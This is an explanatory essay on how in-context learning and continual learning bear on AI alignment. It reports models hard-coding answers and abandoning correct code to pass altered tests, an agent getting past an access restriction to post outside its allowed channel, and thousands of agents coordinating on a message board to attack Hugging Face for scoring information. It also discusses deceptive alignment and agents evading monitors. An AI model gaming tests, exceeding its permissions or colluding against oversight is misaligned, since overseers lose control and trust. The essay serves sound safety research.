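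Newer models also follow bad feedback, though often for a different reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave models programming problems with some incorrect tests, which they made by swapping the expected answers of two correct tests. If a program should return 5 for one input and 8 for another, the altered tests required 8 and 5. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed, which might be correct or altered.

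GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both abandoned correct programs to pass the altered tests. Claude's accuracy kept falling over successive attempts, while GPT-5's went up and down because it often undid a bad change when the next test was correct.

Chen and colleagues call all of this in-context reward hacking, but for most models, 40–70% of the errors came from programs that broke the original specification or solved a different problem. The models often concluded they had misunderstood the problem. GPT-5's reversals also look more like changes in belief than a change in aim.

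A better candidate for a change of aim is hard coding, where the program simply contains the expected answer for a particular test. This passes the test without solving the problem. In Qwen3 8B, a small model, training affected how often it happened:

| Qwen3 8B | Errors identified | Hard coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team's training | 229 | 73 | 32% |
| After training with correct tests | 855 | 435 | 51% |
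| After training that included altered tests | 85 | 15 | 18% |

The same kind of feedback therefore had very different effects depending on the model's weights. Training for success on reliable tests made the model more likely to exploit unreliable ones, but including unreliable tests in training largely prevented this.

### Examples and inherited histories

Context can also change a model's behavior without any reward. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving reckless financial advice, also gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first found this after changing models' weights, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the context.

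In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the examples have this effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. The advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users in one condition and, with the same wording, as documents to consult in the other.

The documents led to misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Presenting the advice as an assistant's answers raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With financial examples, the rate was still 28.6% on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or crime. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue in the style of the documents, the rate for the documents rose from 0% to 68%.

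Eight answers about money give a model very little information about how to answer a question on philosophy, so most of the broader pattern must come from the weights. The examples probably lead the model to continue a character it learned to imitate in training. Several other models showed no difference between the two conditions, so the effect also depends heavily on the weights.

A history of actions can have a similar effect. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, introduced a simulation in which an agent trades stocks. The agent is instructed to pursue one goal, such as profit, while other people send it messages pressing it to pursue another, such as lower emissions. The agents tended to drift from their assigned goal, partly because they increasingly copied patterns in their context as it grew longer.

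Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/T,

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total. If an agent has 70 of its 100 dollars in the first kind and 30 in the second, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The team then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from profit toward emissions. With its history in their context, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

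Some of this drift may not reflect a change of aim. In a related experiment, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also drifted when it wasn't clearly instructed to reinvest money already in stocks, and stopped when it was.

Another experiment reversed the goals. A model first pursued profit under its own instructions, and the team then rewrote those instructions to name emissions instead. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit. It followed its history toward emissions in one experiment and toward profit in the other, which suggests that the goal came from the context rather than a fixed preference in the weights. In both experiments, the messages also pressured it toward the same goal as its history, but in the first setting such pressure alone had not changed which goal it pursued.

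### Reports on long-running agents

Experiments like these use short simulations, while some agents now work for days. The model in OpenAI's report was in limited internal use, and its user had told it to share its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and posted its method there, after spending an hour getting past a restriction meant to stop it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that restriction.

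The model got the goal of posting on GitHub from text in its context. Its persistence probably came from training, since the earlier models stopped at the same obstacle. The model might have misjudged which instructions took priority, but that doesn't explain why it continued after it hit the restriction.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Attention is prone to such lapses in long contexts. An agent that has lost track of an instruction can behave just like one whose aim has changed. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer, so some apparent changes of aim were probably failures to retrieve the instructions.

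The most detailed evidence on aims spreading between agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They examined an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

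The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Some of them, looking for ways to cheat, found a place to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test scored them.

Participation in the attack spread quickly through the messages, rising from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. Agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent near the end of its run passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left, and that second agent then directed hundreds of others.

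Most agents joined the attack to get a passing score, an aim they already had from the test. The messages changed their beliefs about how to achieve it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification and the investigators didn't have time to check it in detail.

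Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others, which is harder to explain as a means to their own success. At least one hesitated, then agreed after other agents pressed it. The outcome these agents worked toward seems to have changed from passing their own tests to helping the group pass.

But several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they had little to give up. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, so they might have been willing to help before they read any messages.

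### Formed during the run or triggered by it

An aim that appears late in a run may have formed during the run, or something in the context may have triggered a disposition already in the weights. An observer can't tell which by watching the run. The agent's written reasoning can show when it first mentions the aim, but not whether training had already made that aim likely.

One event in the incident suggests that the agents had a disposition to leave messages. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software that held it, which erased the messages. By July 8, new agents had started leaving messages again, and the agent that set up the main board didn't know about any earlier board. The practice therefore returned without shared text. However, the new agents had similar impossible tasks and similar software, so they could have worked out the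 same solution from scratch.

The agents' mailboxes show that independent invention and copying can happen together. One agent created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Other agents began using its version, and a third agent looked at a mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. The investigators could distinguish invention from copying because they had records of what the agents read and wrote. Such records can show that an idea spread through text, but not why the agents were ready to accept it.

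To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the context and the weights independently. Suppose a developer has saved versions of a model from before and after a certain stage of training. Each version continues the same run many times, with and without the messages from other agents. The invented figures below show how often it gives up its own task to help the group:

| | Before the training | After the training |
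|---|---|---|
| Without the messages | 1% | 2% |
| With the messages | 4% | 60% |

The messages add 3 percentage points before the training and 58 after it. The aim therefore depends on both, because the training made the model responsive to the messages and the messages brought out the behavior. Researchers who varied only the messages would wrongly attribute the behavior to the messages alone.

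This doesn't show where the content of the aim came from. The next step would be to change the goal promoted in the messages. For example, the other agents could ask for help with honest solutions, or with an arbitrary goal that the model is unlikely to have met in training. If the aim formed during the run, it should change to match the new messages. If the context triggered a disposition, the model should return to its original aim or show no new aim. A disposition should also appear after a short cue, whereas an aim learned from experience should appear only after most of the relevant history.

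By this standard, Gemini's misaligned answers look triggered, since eight examples produced behavior far beyond their content. Qwen's choice of stocks looks more like an aim taken from the context, because it changed with the history. Even so, the tendency to continue a history must be in the weights, since GPT-5.1 resisted the same history.

Outside researchers haven't been able to make the comparison for the Hugging Face agents. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model, and its training was outside the scope of their investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehavior. A single replay wouldn't be enough because, as OpenAI notes, a model may act differently by chance or because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. Each combination of weights and context would need many runs,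 ending with choices where helping the group and getting a good score require different actions.

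## Consequences for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to work toward what its developers intend. Developers do this mainly through training, and then test the trained system. But a trained system that keeps learning on its own might come to work toward something else, through a process that nobody designed.

### When training produces an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known version of this worry. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that also searches, the network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta") and its objective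 is called the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective, but not the mesa-objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things would still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

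Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a network that searches, rather than one with a fixed set of habits. The optimization that goes into each task is

(P − f(x))/N + x,

where P is the total effort available in training and N is the number of tasks that need different behavior. The network does an amount x of optimization for itself on each task, and producing a network that can do this costs f(x). Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N tasks, whereas the network can apply all of x to the task it faces. The table shows the best choice of x if P is 100 and f(x) is x², both invented for illustration.

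| Tasks (N) | Best x | Total per task | Total per task if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The more varied the tasks, the more the network gains by working out what to do while it runs. This agrees with Jiuqi Wang's finding that a transformer learned to run temporal-difference updates only when its training tasks varied enough. But the model doesn't show that such a network would have an objective of its own, since a bandit player can also work out the best choice while it runs just by updating a few estimates.

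Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behavior alone can't show that a system is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it. They nevertheless named Wang's 2016 networks and *RL²* as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

### The 2020 debate about Botvinick's work

In August 2020, Adam Scholl posted *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. He summarized an interview in which Botvinick, one of the researchers behind the prefrontal theory, described how a second learning algorithm had emerged in his group's networks without anyone intending it. This seemed to require only a system with memory whose weights are trained by reinforcement learning on a series of similar tasks.

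Scholl found this alarming because many future AI systems might meet these conditions. He considered the networks a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it. In the discussion that followed, he added that if the prefrontal cortex acquires its learning algorithm this way, then the only highly capable general learner we know of has this feature, and advanced AI may have it too.

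Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. The best policy for a bandit task must take past rewards into account, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Shah agreed that the networks learned through their activations, but he didn't think this should change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization. If the term means that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, experiments on the network's behavior provide almost no evidence either way. If it just means learning without changing the weights, any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning will do it.

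Hubinger agreed that the results gave little information about the networks' internal structure and so weren't new evidence of mesa-optimization. Scholl later updated his post to note that both men disagreed with him.

Another commenter distinguished "task location", in which a network can already do many tasks and only has to identify which one it faces, from "task learning", in which it gains abilities it lacked when training ended. The commenter classed bandits as task location but acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between the two. The distinction matters for safety because developers can try to test all the abilities a network already has, but not those it has yet to acquire.

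Later evidence mostly supports Shah's side for the simulated networks. Ortega's network kept a count of heads and tails, and Alver and Precup found signs of a running estimate of which task the network faced. Even Harlow's task, where the pictures are always new, has only two possibilities, because either one picture or the other brings the reward. Fang and Rajan later trained a transformer that reliably solved new mazes with no sign of planning a route step by step, although Scholl had found it hard to imagine how a network could do this without something like a search.

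Reasoning models and Jensen's networks are better candidates for mesa-optimizers because both do a kind of search. But neither case shows that the system has an objective different from the one it was trained on.

The argument from the brain depends on which process counts as the outer loop. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who may decide not to have children. In the prefrontal theory, the outer loop is dopamine-driven learning during a person's life. So a mismatch between people's goals and what evolution selected for doesn't show that prefrontal activity is also mismatched with the dopamine system that trained it.

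Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, suggested thinking of the brain instead as a steered optimizer, a system whose aims are continually shaped by reward signals while it runs. Byrnes suggests that a person whose aims matched these signals perfectly might be something like a hedonist. This model fits the prefrontal theory better than the analogy with evolution does, but it describes a system whose training never ends, unlike a language model with fixed weights.

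### Short tests and long histories

Experiments haven't settled whether today's models are mesa-optimizers, but the two-loop picture still raises a practical concern that tests on short contexts may miss behavior that develops over long ones.

How serious this is depends on how the risk builds up. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each step, 1,000 tests of 20 steps should reveal about two cases. But if it misbehaves only after 500 steps of experience, no number of 20-step tests will reveal it.

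There is direct evidence that some misbehavior depends on experience. GPT-4o-mini, for example, falsified its checklist only after feedback on earlier attempts. However, long contexts don't always cause problems. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested barely drifted by themselves, but some drifted after taking over another model's history. The content of the context may therefore matter more than its length. This would help testers, who can write a history in advance instead of waiting for one to develop.

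It's less clear whether this would work for an agent with months of memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on continual learning (learning that persists while a system is in use), cites Alex Mallen's argument that developers could create artificial memories as large as real ones, but would find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that link real memories. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared how models behave with artificial and real memories.

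The alternative is to keep testing the system as it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, recommend this for systems that adapt in their context, in external storage or in their weights. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. Repeated testing would take more resources, and a change could still do harm between tests.

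Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A system with the wrong objective might behave well during training to avoid being changed, then stop once it concludes that training is over. It could infer this from an unusually long run, or from having a larger memory than it had in training. This argument is theoretical, and the cheating and drift that researchers have observed in long runs have simpler explanations.

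### Aims that inspecting the weights would miss

A second concern is that inspecting or editing a model's weights may miss aims held in its context. For example, someone who understood the simulated prefrontal network's weights perfectly would know how it responds to any series of rewards, but not which arm it currently prefers.

Something similar can happen with goals. Qwen3-235B pursued different goals after different histories with the same weights, so inspecting the weights couldn't have revealed which goal it was pursuing.

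In that case, anyone could have found the goal by reading the history. An aim is harder to find when the context never states it. In the customer service example, the history contained only refunds and good ratings, with no instruction to seek ratings. If an agent started to care about ratings for their own sake, neither the weights alone nor any single line of the text would show it.

The claim that inspectors would miss such an aim is conjecture. To test it, researchers could give one copy of a model an unusual aim by changing its weights, and give another copy the same aim through a long history that never states it. Separate groups of inspectors who don't know the aim would then look for it in the weights, the activations or the text. Nobody appears to have tried this.

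Editing the weights could still help even if the editor doesn't know what aim the model has picked up from the history. Given the same history as Qwen, GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal, so some models can resist the history's influence. An edit that made Qwen respond in the same way would protect it against many different histories. But the edited model would still process the history, which would remain in the context.

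### What deleting the context removes

A model with fixed weights loses whatever it learned in a context when that context is deleted. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people can't form new lasting memories.

In practice, agents write a lot down. When a long context is nearly full, many agents summarize it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that this works the same way as saving memories. Removing what an agent has learned therefore requires finding its summaries, its saved notes, and any messages it has sent to other agents.

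*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also warns that aims could spread between agents that share a memory. Mallen argues that some aims are especially likely to spread, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass this aim on to later copies. This is a conjecture about future systems. In the Hugging Face incident, messages spread quickly between agents, but they mostly changed the agents' beliefs about how to get a passing score.

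What a model learns in context can also get into its weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this deliberately, using one model in two roles:

1. The "teacher" sees a task and an expert's demonstration of how to do it.
2. The "student" sees only the task and writes a response.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

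Afterward, the model should behave more as if it had seen the demonstration, even with an empty context. The method is meant for teaching skills and facts, but it might also transfer other effects of the context, including a change in the model's goal. The best evidence for this is still the small experiment by McKee-Reid and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini edited its reward code, though very rarely, after training on its own successes.

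The weights and circumstances that produced the behavior also remain after the context is deleted, which may be why OpenAI's agents soon replaced the message board they had lost.

### Whether readable text is easier to monitor

If an agent has to keep learning, there are good reasons to have it store what it learns as text, because people and monitoring programs can read a memory file, see when each entry was added, and remove suspicious ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter could check what an agent has chosen to keep as well as what it has read. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators used written records to tell which agents had invented an idea and which had copied it.

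Reading an agent's notes is a poor way to predict its behavior unless the notes reflect the computation that drives that behavior. An agent might write down one reason and act on another, or record a harmless-looking phrase that has a special effect on later runs. One way to check is to change a note, leave everything else the same, and see whether the behavior changes as the note's meaning would suggest.

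Even an honest note can have effects that are hard to predict. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, coding strategies drawn from ordinary bug fixes made an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A monitor looking for harmful content would probably have approved the strategies. Models also respond differently to the same text. In an informal test in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

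What an agent learns is easier to inspect and delete when it is stored as text than as a weight change, but it is also easier to spread. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files could copy them and start a new version of itself on another model without stealing any weights. It is a reasonable guess that text is safer overall, but nobody appears to have compared how well monitors detect the same change in goals in notes and in weights.

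### The case for acting on the weights

All four concerns may seem to exaggerate the importance of the context. With fixed weights, a model is a fixed function from contexts to behavior. If it starts cheating after 50 low scores, its weights already gave it that disposition at release, and the context only brought it out. Shah's reply to Scholl supports this view, because learning within a task is just part of how a good policy responds to its history.

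On this view, training is the right place to intervene. Deleting a harmful context doesn't stop a user from producing it again, and millions of conversations may contain similar ones. But these conversations all use the same weights, so a single change to the weights can improve the model's responses in all of them.

Several results support this. Training Qwen3 8B with COBALT made it hard-code less often when the training included misleading tests, but more often when all the tests were correct. OpenAI found that training its model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. Gemini misbehaves on unrelated topics after being given a few pieces of bad financial advice, and this misbehavior seems to come mostly from its weights.

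A model's weights determine how it responds to each context, but developers can't find out what all the responses are. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, and testing and training can directly cover only a tiny fraction of them. Developers have to rely on good behavior carrying over to contexts they haven't tried, and long histories are among the hardest to cover.

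A computer's processor also determines how every program runs, but the usual remedy for a virus is to remove it, not redesign the processor. How far this comparison applies to a language model depends on how much of the behavior comes from the context. Training is the natural remedy for Gemini's broad misbehavior. Qwen's goal came from the history, so removing the history would help immediately, while training could make the model less likely to adopt such goals in future. Developers will probably need both remedies.

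### If the weights keep changing

The argument for intervening during training assumes that training ends before people use the system. Brains have no such endpoint, because their synapses keep changing throughout life, sometimes within seconds.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that lasting changes of this kind are essential to human learning and that a model with fixed weights can't imitate them. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its context and space to take notes. He predicts that it still couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks, however long it thought.

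Byrnes's reason is that some ideas depend on a long series of others. For example, a student has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. The student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that made no sense in the first week may be clear by the fifth. The language model uses the same weights for every token and has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the page. Byrnes thinks writing notes doesn't solve this, because the model has to make sense of the notes with the same weights and layers.

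A commenter replied that the key-value cache can do much the same job as updated weights. The model could write a clear explanation of a matrix, store a useful representation of it in the cache, and build on that when it writes about multiplication. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might teach it to do this well. But a late layer's results can reach the early layers at the next token only through the written token, which can carry at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The restriction is partial, because later layers can still read the earlier results from the cache.

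Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the evidence so far comes from much simpler tasks. Jiuqi Wang's transformer makes only one temporal-difference update per layer, which fits Byrnes's point about layers. On the other side, Laskin's transformer, with fixed weights, reproduced the improvement of agents whose weights were changing. Byrnes is reluctant to take that result at face value, and learning to find a goal in a small grid is far less demanding than learning a new field of mathematics.

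Byrnes presents this as a narrow point about what models can learn, but it matters for alignment if developers respond by building systems whose weights change during use. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was less difficult than it seems. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. None of these statements is about how to make continual learning safe.

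If continual learning does arrive, a model that passes its tests on release may have different dispositions a month later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety training is stored in the same weights that continual learning would change, so a model could forget it while learning something else. An article in Lawfare similarly warns that behavior a developer has removed could return through training during use. Every self-training model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, which is some evidence for this concern. But those models trained on data they generated, and models that learn from ordinary work might change in other ways.

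*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares a model that learns continually to a person learning on the job. Someone whose pay depends on billable hours may gradually become less honest about them. A model whose weights change to make it better at its job could drift in the same way, under rewards its developer didn't choose. The post also suggests that reflection could change a model's aims. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them. Models now usually lose the conclusions of such reflection when the context ends, but a model that learned continually could keep them. Both ideas are conjecture, based mainly on comparisons with people.

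One proposed safeguard is character training, which aims to give a model stable values. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for character training strong enough to survive later changes to the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a small amount of this training, perhaps daily, for as long as the model keeps learning. It also suggests limiting how far the weights can move from the version that developers tested.

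Continual training might also weaken one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system has a reason to hide its objective only if it expects the threat of modification to eventually end, either because training stops or because of something the system does. A system whose training never ended would have less reason to expect the threat to end on its own, but it could still expect to escape modification through its own actions. Continual training would also help only if it kept correcting the system's objective, and training that rewards only success at the job might not.
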